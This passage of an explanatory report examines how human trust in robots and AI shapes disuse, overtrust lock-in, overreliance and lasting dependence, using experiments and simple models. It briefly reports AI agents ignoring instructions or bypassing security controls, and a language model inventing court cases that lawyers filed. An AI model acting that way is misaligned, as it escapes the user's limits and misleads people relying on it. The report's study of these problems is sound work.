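where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. With m at 0.4 and n₀ at 4, one correct answer should raise the belief by 12 points, to 52 percent. Participants' beliefs responded about half as strongly as the rule prescribes, which here would mean a rise of about 6 points. People also delegated less when they expected less of the AI, so a bad start could reduce use for a while even though nothing was hidden. Unlike the disuse trap, this kind of disuse should fade as successes accumulate.

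In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 users of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. Each participant read descriptions of five kinds of failure, such as ignoring instructions or bypassing a security control, and rated how likely they would be to delegate again. On a five-point scale, those who had experienced a failure were almost a full point more willing to delegate than those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Many had found ways to cope, such as giving more explicit instructions or checking the agent's work. One participant had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the fix by hand, but was still somewhat likely to delegate again.

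This suggests that people may keep delegating after an agent fails, but it is weak evidence against the disuse trap. The ratings measure what people said they would do, not what they did. Mittal and colleagues also recruited frequent users of agents, which excluded anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience. The study did not examine whether people who stop using an agent can see what it would have done. They usually cannot, because an agent given no tasks produces no work to inspect.

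In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied actual behavior by organizing 24 quiz matches between teams of experienced trivia players. Each team had two AI teammates built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, any player, human or AI, could buzz in and answer while a moderator was still reading the question. A wrong answer could cost points and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

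One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence after receiving the beginning of a question about a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. This resembles the hot stove effect, in which one bad experience stops people from having later experiences that might correct their impression.

Most muting was nevertheless sensible. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have if their AI teammates had stayed active. Teams muted too late in 73 percent of cases, when the AI may already have lost them points. In the 18 percent of cases where they muted too early, they did so almost ten questions too soon on average, in a game with twenty such questions.

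Whenever the team won a question, it earned a bonus question on which players could see the answers of both AI teammates, muted or not. Players could therefore keep judging what a muted AI knew, but not whether it had become better at deciding when to buzz. The rules also did not let them unmute an AI during the same game, so they could not have acted on any improvement they noticed.

Teams chose their AI teammates again before later rounds, and their choices roughly followed how well the systems had performed. They had also been able to watch AI systems play for other teams, so a bad game with one AI did not cut off all further evidence about it. This is one way the third premise of the trap can fail.

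### The three premises

The first premise, that operators who distrust automation work by hand, has the most support. Muir and Moray's operators rejected automation they distrusted, and the 2026 participants delegated less when they expected the AI to be wrong. But this is only a tendency. Some of Desai and colleagues' participants used the robot's autonomy heavily despite low trust, and people at Dalhousie apparently kept taking advice from an aid they said they distrusted.

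Whether the second premise holds, that manual mode hides the robot's performance, depends mostly on how the system works. It probably held for the slalom robot and may have held for the pump controller. None of these experiments showed the unused automation's performance to some operators and hid it from others, as the experiment on trust in strangers did with feedback about people. The slow or incomplete recoveries are therefore consistent with the trap, but they don't show that missing evidence caused them.

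The third premise, that trust does not rise without new evidence, is harder to assess. The Dalhousie result supports it if people had stopped checking the aid. But if they noticed the aid's successes, distrust can persist despite evidence against it, and showing operators what an unused robot would have done may not be enough to restore their trust.

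## How trust keeps a failing robot in autonomous mode

The experiment on trust in strangers suggested that overtrust should be easier to correct than distrust, because an operator who overrates a robot lets it work and can see it fail, provided they notice the failures. Overtrust lock-in is lasting misuse in which the operator's trust leads them to check the robot less, so they miss the failures that would lower that trust.

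In overtrust lock-in, the robot's failures leave evidence that anyone who looks can find, such as a scrape on a door frame the robot has clipped. A colleague who walks past, or a technician who reads the robot's logs a month later, can therefore end the lock-in. In the disuse trap, the missing evidence doesn't exist, so somebody usually has to switch the robot on to end the trap.

Overtrust lock-in also requires failures that are easy to miss. A robot that hits a wall and stops will get its operator's attention however much they trust it, but one that skips a room while searching a building may not. The crew of the Royal Majesty, for example, failed to notice for 24 hours that their ship was off course.

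Failures are even harder to notice from a distance. Lee and See quote a plant operator from Zuboff's 1988 book who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the color of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable once computer controls took those cues away. The operator of a remote robot starts out without such cues and has only a camera picture and a status readout.

### What an inattentive operator sees

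Suppose a robot succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks and the operator would succeed on 90 percent. If only success matters, the operator should take over. Whether they do depends on how many of the robot's failures they notice.

Let r be the robot's true success rate and d the share of its failures that the operator notices. If the operator counts every task without a noticed failure as a success, the robot's apparent success rate is

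r_app = 1 − d(1 − r).

The robot fails about ten times in 50 tasks. An operator who notices 90 percent of those failures sees an apparent success rate of 82 percent, which is below their own 90 percent, so they take over. An operator who notices 10 percent of them, or about one failure, sees a success rate of 98 percent and leaves the robot in charge. Both beliefs fit what the operators observe, so the second operator could keep a careful tally for months and still overestimate the robot's success rate by 18 percentage points.

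The two cases divide where the apparent success rate equals the operator's own rate, m:

d* = (1 − m)/(1 − r).

Here d* is 0.5, so an operator who notices fewer than half of the failures keeps the robot on. If the robot succeeded only 60 percent of the time, the operator would have to miss more than three quarters of its failures to keep it on. At 85 percent, missing just over a third would be enough. Overtrust lock-in therefore happens most easily when the robot is only a little worse than its operator, which is also when it does the least harm.

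An operator may have stopped paying attention because the robot used to deserve their trust. When it succeeded at 98 percent of tasks, an operator who noticed a tenth of its failures would have seen one failure in every 500 tasks. If a dirty sensor then lowers the success rate to 80 percent, the robot fails ten times as often, but to that operator its success rate appears to drop only from 99.8 to 98 percent.

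If this operator knew that they noticed only one failure in ten, they could multiply the number they noticed by ten to get the true number. They can't work out what share they notice from the noticed failures alone, because a fully attentive operator would also see one failure in 50 tasks from a robot that succeeds 98 percent of the time.

### Trust and monitoring

Trust can preserve itself in this way only if d falls as trust rises. The main evidence that it does comes from Muir and Moray, who found that operators of a simulated process plant monitored the automation less the more they trusted it.

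This correlation could arise in either direction. Trust may have made operators watch less, or operators who watched less may have seen fewer problems and so trusted more. Overtrust lock-in requires both effects, so the ambiguity matters less than usual, though the strength of each effect remains unknown. With a few exceptions, operators' trust changed very little with experience, which fits lock-in less well. If trust strongly reinforced itself, it should have kept rising among operators who started out trusting.

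In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant simulation and repeated the experiment, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Lee measured performance by production score, number of manual operations and share of time in automatic mode, so the replication provides evidence about trust and use but does not test the finding about monitoring.

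Failures had a relatively small effect on trust in these replications, whereas Muir and Moray had found that any sign of incompetence reduced it. If the replications are closer to the truth, noticing a failure may not be enough to end overtrust lock-in. An operator can see the robot clip a doorway, blame the doorway and leave the robot in autonomous mode.

### Failures missed by busy people

Researchers can more easily test whether people miss failures that are in plain view. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simple computer simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and handled faults. The automation occasionally missed a fault, and people were supposed to step in. They caught about a third of these failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it switched between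 high and low every ten minutes.

These detection rates fall on either side of the dividing line in the example above. If a robot succeeded 80 percent of the time, an operator who noticed a third of its failures would think it succeeded 93 percent of the time and leave it in autonomous mode. An operator who noticed four fifths of the failures would estimate 84 percent and take over.

The people in the 1993 experiment could see the failures. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people only the gauges to monitor, they caught nearly all the failures. Thackray and Touchstone had found the same in 1989 with operators whose only task was monitoring.

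Students in a laboratory may be bad at the job, and laboratory automation fails far more often than real equipment. Lee and See describe two follow-up experiments that addressed these doubts, one in 1994 with highly experienced pilots and one in 1996 with infrequent faults. Both produced the same pattern. The 1996 result matters more for robots, because most robots that people leave unattended don't fail often.

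None of this shows that trust caused the misses, since an operator busy watching the fuel gauge may overlook a failure even in a machine they distrust. Lee and See offer one possible explanation, a cycle of rising trust and less vigilant monitoring. The comparison between constant and alternating reliability supports an explanation like this, because both groups had the same other tasks and differed only in what the automation had led them to expect. Workload is still the larger factor, and it can produce overtrust lock-in even when trust plays little part at the start, because a busy operator misses failures and comes to trust the robot after seeing so few.

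### How attention fades and returns

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey treat this kind of complacency as an attention problem that changes with experience. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe two feedback loops that would drive this change.

In one loop, good advice raises trust, and trust reduces the effort people put into checking. Because the automation is usually right, skipping checks usually does no harm, which encourages people to skip more. Other researchers have called a similar process learned carelessness. The opposing loop starts when a person notices a failure, which lowers their trust and makes them resume checking. Manzey and colleagues expected noticed failures to have a much stronger effect than good advice.

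They tested this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the participant accepted or rejected the diagnosis. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click on tank levels, flow readings or graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. These clicks let the software log exactly what each person had checked.

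In the second of two experiments, 88 engineering students worked with an aid that carried out the repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 people who had not seen the aid fail before accepted this final diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

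One early failure also made people check more thoroughly. Among those who received 20 correct diagnoses, people who had seen the failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for those who had not. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking at the higher level for the rest of the two-hour session. Operators may therefore report renewed trust well before they go back to checking less, which is one reason trainers might deliberately show people failures.

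The evidence for the loop that lowers attention is weaker. Trust rose with each block of correct diagnoses, but necessary checks did not decline significantly. A longer run of successes did not make people more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis either. Among participants who had not seen a failure, 6 of 22 accepted it after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. In the first experiment, participants checked less over time, but only on readings that were useful but not necessary, which was a sensible way to save effort.

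Manzey and colleagues note that in real work these effects develop over months or years, and that a few hours in a laboratory may not reproduce them. Their simulation also could not have produced lasting overtrust lock-in. If a participant accepted a wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red, so the participant could see within about a minute that the repair had failed. No such light comes on when a robot skips a room.

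Long use of automation may also weaken the operator's reasons to take over. The first experiment compared three versions of the aid, which was then removed. People who had used a version that left them to stabilize the system themselves had become better at it by the end, while those whose aid had done it for them had not, although the effect was weak. If lack of practice lowered the operator in the earlier example from 90 to 80 percent, the operator would do no better than the robot, so leaving the robot in charge would no longer be a mistake.

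### Looking without seeing

Many of the people who accepted wrong diagnoses had checked, unlike the operators described so far who failed to notice a failure.

In the first experiment, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 people using it accepted the diagnosis. In a comparison group without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aid therefore led people to miss a fault that most of them could have found by themselves, even though their instructions warned them to check.

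Only 7 of the 18 had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. In the logs, people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened all the information they needed to check it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.

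Eleven people are too few to show how common this is, but professionals do it too. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study in which pilots looked at the display showing their autopilot's mode and were still wrong about which mode it was in. They also cite an aircraft icing experiment in which pilots followed a wrong recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

Checking a robot inattentively may make overtrust lock-in worse than not checking it at all. An operator who knows they haven't looked at the robot for an hour has some reason to doubt their opinion of it, but one who glanced at the camera picture every few minutes and saw what they expected will believe they have confirmed an hour of successes.

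### When light monitoring is reasonable

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling people complacent merely because they miss failures. Monitoring takes effort, and an operator who watches reliable automation lightly may be striking the right balance between that effort and the chance of a failure. Moray called monitoring that strikes this balance eutactic. Lee and See proposed it as an alternative to the cycle of trust and inattention.

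The balance is easy to write down. Let c be the cost of checking a task and L the loss from a failure that a check would have prevented. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − r)L > c.

Suppose a check takes one minute and an undetected failure adds 20 minutes of work. If the robot succeeds 98 percent of the time, skipping the check adds an average of 0.4 minutes per task, so the operator should skip it. If the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time, skipping it adds an average of 4 minutes, so the operator should check every task.

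Moray's objection is partly correct, because nobody can identify overtrust lock-in by counting missed failures. An operator who correctly believes that a robot succeeds 98 percent of the time will skip checks and miss most of its failures. An operator who believes the same of a robot that succeeds only 80 percent of the time will skip the same checks. That decision is reasonable given the belief, but it prevents the operator from finding out that the belief is false.

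Light monitoring doesn't have to lead to a false belief. Suppose an operator properly checks one task in ten, chosen at random. Over 50 tasks with the 80 percent robot, they make five checks and find one failure on average. Dividing one failure by five checks gives the correct failure rate of 20 percent. The locked-in operator has also noticed one failure, but divides by all 50 tasks and gets 2 percent. The mistake is counting unchecked tasks as successes, and a person who looks at a task but misses the failure makes it without knowing. Even the careful operator needs patience, because there is about a one in three chance that all five checks will find a success.

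To distinguish well-judged light monitoring from lock-in, an experimenter would need an independent record of every failure, a log of what the operator checked, measures of the burden of checking and the harm from missed failures, and the operator's own estimate of the robot's success rate. The experimenter could then make the robot worse without announcing it. After a delay, an operator who had judged the robot well should lower their estimate and either check more or take over, while a locked-in operator would do neither. A simpler test would be to give operators the full failure record, since those who had judged the robot correctly would have no reason to change what they do.

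Existing experiments cover only parts of this. Manzey and colleagues followed Moray and Inagaki in defining the checks an ideal operator would make, so they could show that people fell slightly short of that standard. They did not weigh the effort of a check against the consequences of an error, and their aid never became permanently worse. Moray's interpretation could also apply to the 1993 flight simulation, because it makes sense to watch automation more closely when its reliability keeps changing.

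In the Dalhousie color experiment, trust eventually declined among people whose aid got worse, even without feedback. This is evidence against lock-in, but participants looked at every picture themselves and had no other task. People also catch most automation failures under those conditions.

### Trust and bad advice from AI

Recent experiments with AI advisers measure trust immediately before each decision, which the older work rarely did. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave each participant 30 problems in a row. Two groups of 30 people answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's recommendation and could change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

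Srinivasan and Thomason measured overreliance as how often people who had disagreed with the AI switched to its answer when it was wrong. Trust was positively correlated with overreliance, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.78. Doctors with high trust accepted 26 percent of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, doctors rejected 68 percent of correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

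These correlations are much higher than the weak relationship between trust and dependence that Patton and Wickens found across people. One reason is that Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all decisions by trust level and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Their figures describe how average behavior changes with trust and would overstate how well trust predicts a particular doctor's next choice. Because each group pools decisions from different doctors, a few who always trusted the AI and always accepted its advice could also produce part of the pattern without anyone's trust having changed their behavior.

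One of their tests suggests why high trust leads to errors. People who rated their trust above 8 accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer to a science question. The pause added no information about the question or the AI, so at least some of the errors must have come from deciding too quickly.

Participants saw the correct answer after every problem, so they soon learned of any failure. The experiment therefore tests whether trust leads people to accept errors, but not what happens in overtrust lock-in when the errors stay hidden. People with high trust accepted more errors even with this feedback. Without it, they would have had much less reason to lower their trust afterward.

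Overreliance can also come before trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people rely on AI partly to save time or reduce their workload. Someone who accepts answers for these reasons and never checks them may come to trust the model.

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for overreliance outside the laboratory. They had three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and counted an incident as overreliance only when all three agreed. Overreliance incidents grew in number between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread, and made up a sustained share of all incidents. In one incident they reviewed, lawyers unknowingly filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had invented.

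Such a database includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed and reported. The count therefore shows that people often rely on AI without adequate checks, but it is little help in estimating how long overtrust lasts, and it leaves out systems whose failures nobody has found.

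## When the same robot can settle in either mode

A robot that stays in one mode could not necessarily have settled in the other, even though distrust can keep a capable robot in manual mode and trust can keep a failing one in autonomous mode. For example, an operator who is very confident in their own driving may choose manual control however well the robot did on its first day.

A stronger claim is that two identical robots with identical operators could settle permanently in different modes because one robot hit a wall on the first morning. Such a system is bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same conditions, and its starting point or a disturbance determines which one it reaches. In a bistable system, one good demonstration can have a permanent effect if it is large enough. If there is only one stable state, the effect of any demonstration wears off, and a lasting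 change requires a different robot, operator or interface.

### Bistability and what resembles it

Ecologists have long asked the same question about lakes, forests and oceans. They call conditions identical when the outside influences are identical, meaning those that affect the system without being affected by it. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, count anything that changes along with the system as part of it. So if an operator's driving gets worse while the robot drives, driving skill is part of the system, not one of its conditions.

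A resting state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. An operator can stay in manual mode for a long time even if that state is not stable. The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that trust is recovering slowly, since two operators may differ for months although both are heading for the same level of trust. *Community assembly* uses the term "alternative transient states" for ecological communities that differ in this way before they reach a stable state.

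Habit can be easier to recognize. Two operators may trust the robot equally, but one keeps steering because they always have, while the other lets the robot steer. The threshold in Gao and Lee's model produces this effect.

A large enough disturbance can move a bistable system out of either state. This distinguishes bistability from a permanent change, such as a manager deleting the robot's navigation software, after which no amount of trust will bring autonomous mode back.

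A system shows hysteresis when it switches one way at a different point from where it switches back. A bistable system can do this when conditions slowly change and then change back, but an ordinary delay can look the same. If the robot gets worse and recovers within an hour, but trust takes a day to catch up, the operator will be late both to stop using the robot and to start using it again. If the robot's performance changes more slowly, a gap caused by delay shrinks, but one caused by bistability remains.

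Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose that trust follows a hysteresis cycle, like a magnetic material that stays magnetized after the field around it weakens. In their proposal, trust moves between distrust and calibrated trust as the system fails or meets the person's expectations. It falls more readily than it recovers, and it becomes harder to change the longer it stays at either end.

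Unrein and colleagues offer no data for the cycle. They also assume that the person has to keep working with the system and so keeps receiving evidence, which gives a distrusted system the chance to regain trust. The cycle therefore describes a delay that depends on history, rather than two permanent outcomes for a steadily reliable robot.

### An illustrative model

A small model shows when the loop between trust and mode is bistable. It is this report's own illustration and has not been fitted to data.

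Let T be the operator's trust and c the robot's success rate, both between 0 and 1. While the robot works, trust moves toward c at rate a. While the operator works by hand, trust moves at rate b toward m, a prior impression that the operator falls back on without new evidence. If u is the share of time in autonomous mode, then

dT/dt = u a (c − T) + (1 − u) b (m − T).

The share u depends on how trust compares with self-confidence, T₀:

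u = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(T − T₀))).

When trust equals self-confidence, the operator uses each mode half the time. The number k sets how sharply the choice responds to a difference between trust and self-confidence. If trust is 0.1 higher than self-confidence, the robot works 62 percent of the time when k is 5 and 88 percent when k is 20.

Trust rests where dT/dt is zero. If a and b are equal, this happens where

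T = m + (c − m)u.

The left side of this equation is a straight line with a slope of 1. The right side is an S-shaped curve between m and c. Its slope is k(c − m)u(1 − u), which is largest when u is one half and then equals k(c − m)/4. A curve that is never steeper than the line can cross it only once, so two stable states require

k(c − m) > 4.

The same robot can settle in either mode only if the operator's choice responds sharply to trust and the robot is much better than the operator's prior impression of it.

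Suppose the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time (c = 0.9), the prior impression is 0.3, self-confidence is 0.6, k is 20, and a and b are equal. Then k(c − m) is 12, and trust can settle near 0.30, with the robot almost always idle, or near 0.90, with the robot almost always working. The line and the curve also cross at 0.60, which is a tipping point. If an operator's trust starts at 0.58, it drifts down to 0.30, and if it starts at 0.62, it drifts up to 0.90. If k is 5, k(c − m) is only 3, and trust settles at 0.60 from any starting point.

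Exceeding 4 is necessary for two stable states but does not guarantee them. With the other numbers unchanged and k at 20, there are two stable states only if self-confidence lies between about 0.47 and 0.73. An operator below that range always ends up using the robot. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.8 always ends up working by hand, although the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time. That operator is in the disuse trap even though the system has only one stable state, and a good first week with the robot would only postpone the outcome.

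The model assumes that an operator who uses the robot learns its true success rate. It can also represent overtrust lock-in if c is the apparent success rate instead. For example, a robot that succeeds half the time seems 90 percent successful to an operator who notices only a fifth of its failures. Trust can again settle near 0.30 or 0.90, but manual mode is now the better outcome if the operator's true success rate is 60 percent.

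If operators could judge the robot equally well in both modes, trust would always move toward c and settle only there, so an obvious remedy is to make the robot's performance visible.

### When the trap is only slow

Manual mode is stable in this model only if the pull toward the prior impression is strong enough. Even with trust near 0.30, the operator lets the robot work about 0.25 percent of the time and sees how well it does, but trust falls back between these trials. With the numbers above, if b is less than about 7 percent of a, the pull is too weak and trust climbs to 0.90 from any starting point.

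With no pull toward a first impression, trust takes more than 50 times as long to climb from 0.30 to 0.60 as it would if the robot worked continuously. An observer could easily mistake such a slow recovery for a permanent state. There is little evidence that an operator's belief returns to a first impression without new observations, so slow recovery is a serious rival explanation for lasting disuse.

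An operator who never uses a distrusted robot can stay trapped without such a pull, because they have no reason to change their trust. But if a colleague's praise raises that trust slightly, it stays at the new level, whereas stable distrust would return to the old one.

### Crossing from one mode to the other

Beisner and colleagues (2003) describe two ways an ecological community can shift between stable states. Either a disturbance changes the community itself, such as its population density, while the environment stays constant, or the environment changes. In the illustrative model, a change in the operator's trust corresponds to the first way, and a change in the robot's success rate corresponds to the second.

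Suppose trust rests near 0.90 and the robot slowly gets worse. When its success rate has fallen to 0.80, trust rests at about 0.79 and the tipping point has risen to about 0.64. The distance between them has halved, from 0.30 to 0.15, so a shorter run of bad luck can now end autonomous mode. Below a success rate of about 0.75, the upper resting state disappears and trust falls to about 0.30. If the operator's self-confidence of 0.6 is accurate, the robot is still the better driver at that point.

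Repairing the robot doesn't bring autonomous mode back. Even a perfect success rate only lowers the tipping point from 0.60 to 0.58, and trust remains near 0.30. This is an extreme case of hysteresis, because switching back would require a success rate above 100 percent. With a prior impression of 0.45 instead of 0.3, the operator would leave autonomous mode when the robot's success rate fell below about 0.72 and return to it once the rate rose above about 0.87. Between those two values, the mode would depend on what had happened before.

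Random variation in trust can move the operator across the tipping point even if the robot stays the same. *Tipping the Balance*, an article on cell biology, compares a bistable system to two valleys separated by a hill, where random kicks can send a ball from one valley into the other. An operator's trust might shift in this way after a lucky run with the robot or a colleague's remark.

The average wait before the operator returns to the robot depends strongly on the size of the random changes in trust. Suppose trust takes about an hour to adjust (1/a = 1 hour) and varies around 0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a standard approximation gives an average wait of about 100,000 hours, roughly a working lifetime. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the wait is only about 50 hours. Variation of this size would also end autonomous mode just as often, because the two valleys are equally deep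 when c is 0.9. With a better robot, the autonomous valley is deeper, so the operator spends more time there in the long run.

### Dependence through lost skill

A person can also become locked into using a machine without misjudging it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who repeatedly chooses between doing a task and delegating it to AI. Practice improves the person's skill, S, and delegation erodes it. The share of tasks they delegate, p, rises whenever the AI performs better than they do. If A is the AI's skill, the equations are

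dS/dt = S(1 − S)[(1 − p)(1 − S) − ΔpS]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²].

Here Δ sets how strongly skill decays without practice, and κ sets how quickly delegation responds to performance.

If the person always delegates the same share of tasks, their skill has only one stable level. With Δ at 2 and a third of tasks delegated, skill settles at 0.5. Huang and Vishnoi prove that when delegation can adapt, there are two stable outcomes for any AI skill between 0 and 1. In one, the person becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, and in the other, they lose all their skill and delegate everything.

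The boundary between these outcomes depends on skill and delegation. With Δ at 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, a person with a skill of 0.5 moves toward dependence if they delegate more than a third of their tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the threshold for the same person is 11 percent or less. Better AI therefore makes lasting dependence more likely in this model.

The person in the model correctly compares their own work with the AI's. Once they have lost their skill, delegating gives better results. A robot operator who has stopped driving could stay in autonomous mode for the same reason, while judging both the robot and themselves accurately. Showing an operator the full record of a robot's failures could end overtrust lock-in, but it would not help in this case.

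Some of this depends on the generous assumption that practice eventually makes the person perfect, and so better than any imperfect AI. If the AI were perfect too, only the dependent outcome would remain. Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who learn from the AI's work. If this learning is as strong as the decay, a fully dependent person ends up half as skilled as the AI instead of losing all skill, but there are still two outcomes.

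The two outcomes also persist in simulations with random variation in delegation, which shows that the boundary between them survives some noise. But the variation fades as the person approaches delegating everything or nothing, so the simulations provide little evidence about whether chance could make someone who is already dependent less so. Huang and Vishnoi use made-up data to illustrate how to fit the model, so whether real people behave this way remains to be tested.

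### A tipping point that disappears in a simulation

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulates 400 people who can answer a question alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. They learn about the AI from experience, and they become more inclined to accept answers unchecked when they see others do so.

In a simplified version that treats everyone as identical, people choose only between unchecked use and being careful. The share who use the AI unchecked, v, settles where

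v = 1 / (1 + exp(−q(sv − g))).

Here s is the strength of the social pull, g is the advantage of being careful, and q is how decisively people choose the better option. Two stable states require qs > 4. This has the same form as k(c − m) > 4 because both models use the same S-shaped curve, whose steepest slope contains a factor of one quarter. They also require g to lie within a range, which runs only from about 0.26 to 0.34 when q is 10 and s is 0.6, the strongest social pull that Biswas tried.

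The full simulation showed no hysteresis. Populations that started with low trust ended up in the same place as those that started with high trust at every strength of social pull, even with q at 30, when qs reached 18. As the social pull rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of cases in which people checked the AI's answer fell smoothly from 29 percent to 0.2 percent. Biswas attributes the difference from the simplified version to chance in a finite population, differences between people, and changes in the advantage of being careful as people learn and tasks vary.

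The two models of AI use differ mainly in what could keep a person dependent on the AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, delegating destroys the skill that would make it worthwhile to stop delegating. People in Biswas's simulation lose no skill, and their own experience keeps moving their beliefs toward the AI's true quality. Only other people's behavior could keep them dependent, and the population changes gradually because people differ in how easily they give up checking.

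A population can change gradually even if some of its members are bistable. In the illustrative trust model, operators with self-confidence between 0.47 and 0.73 have two resting states, and all others have one. The average use of a fleet of robots could therefore change smoothly as the robots got worse, even if some operators switched abruptly and did not switch back after a repair.

### What would show bistability in people

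Schröder and colleagues identify four kinds of experiment that can demonstrate alternative stable states. Experimenters can slowly change a condition in both directions and look for different switching points, or disturb the system and see whether it recovers. They can also start identical systems in different states and see whether the systems converge, or treat identical systems alike and see whether they diverge by chance.

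Schröder and colleagues reviewed 35 ecological experiments. Thirteen showed alternative stable states, 8 showed none, and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. To count as stable, a state had to last long enough for all the original organisms to be replaced.

*Alternative stable states in the intestinal ecosystem* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 58 rats different amounts of a gut irritant in their drinking water for a limited time. Conditions were then identical for all the rats. After 38 or 45 days, the rats still fell into two groups that differed in both gut bacteria and level of inflammation.

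An experimenter could randomly give operators a good or bad first experience and then let them work with identical robots. The operators would choose the mode freely and see the robot's performance only while using it. If the system is bistable, the two groups should continue to differ in both their trust and the mode they choose. But if recovery can take 50 times as long as it would with continuous use, even a difference that lasts a month may not be enough to show bistability.

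A second test could help distinguish stable distrust from slow recovery. The experimenter would show some distrustful operators a few of the robot's successes and then stop intervening. If their distrust is stable, a small increase in trust should disappear, while a large enough one should lead them to keep using the robot. If trust is slow to recover, even a small increase should bring it closer to full recovery.

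No experiment on trust in automation seems to have met all these conditions. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, came close in one respect by giving 42 students opposite first experiences with an automated car. Half watched ten videos in which the car handled every situation, and half watched ten in which it failed every time. Everyone then watched 20 more videos, in which the car succeeded about 95, 80 or 70 percent of the time. Each student completed the whole procedure once at each success rate, with two days between sessions.

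Stated trust adjusted quickly. Among students who had seen only failures, the average rating rose from 1.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale after the first video from the 95 percent car. Ayoub and colleagues estimate that ratings matched the car's performance after about four videos in this group and two in the other. Across all 20 videos, the groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly, although their answers to the direct question about trust still did.

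The students' choices did not converge in the same way. Before seeing what the car would do, they said whether they would like to take over. Those who had started with successes made choices that matched the car's performance more often, whatever its success rate. The starting point might have a lasting effect on reliance, but 20 videos of about half a minute each are too few to tell. The students also saw every outcome regardless of their choice, so distrusting the car could not keep them from learning how well it performed.

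The Dalhousie experiments are also partly comparable. A bad start with the aid seemed to have a lasting effect on trust, but there too, people could always see what the aid advised.

Renata and Lee point out in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that studies of trust in automation typically last only hours or days, which may be too short to justify the common assumption that trust converges. In their simulation, trust depends on conversations between team members as well as each person's own experience of the automation. Trust levels within a team did not converge over time, which they report is consistent with data from people. This supports looking for lasting differences in longer studies, but conversation could cause those differences, as could disuse of the automation.

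The way researchers model trust can also hide bistability. In Jeevanandam and Jain's driving model, the next level of trust is

T(next) = αT + βd + γ,

where d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. They accept only values of α between −1 and 1, so on a given type of road trust can rest at only one level, (βd + γ)/(1 − α). A good fit to one short drive is therefore no evidence that a driver has only one resting state.

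### Why all-or-nothing use is not proof

Some people use automation in long, unbroken stretches. *Dynamics of Trust in Automation and Interactive Decision Making* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2021) compared the two best and two worst performers in a driving simulation. The worst performers relied on either the automation or themselves for longer periods, while the best used the automation briefly and consistently. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, and long stretches in one mode could come from habit rather than trust.

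Operators can also form two groups because they differ from one another. Suppose everyone can see that a robot succeeds 75 percent of the time, and k is 20. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.6 would use it 95 percent of the time, and one with a self-confidence of 0.9 would use it 5 percent of the time. Each operator has only one resting state. *Emergence of bimodal cell population responses* shows that cells, too, can form two distinct groups because they contain different amounts of certain proteins, even though each cell responds gradually.

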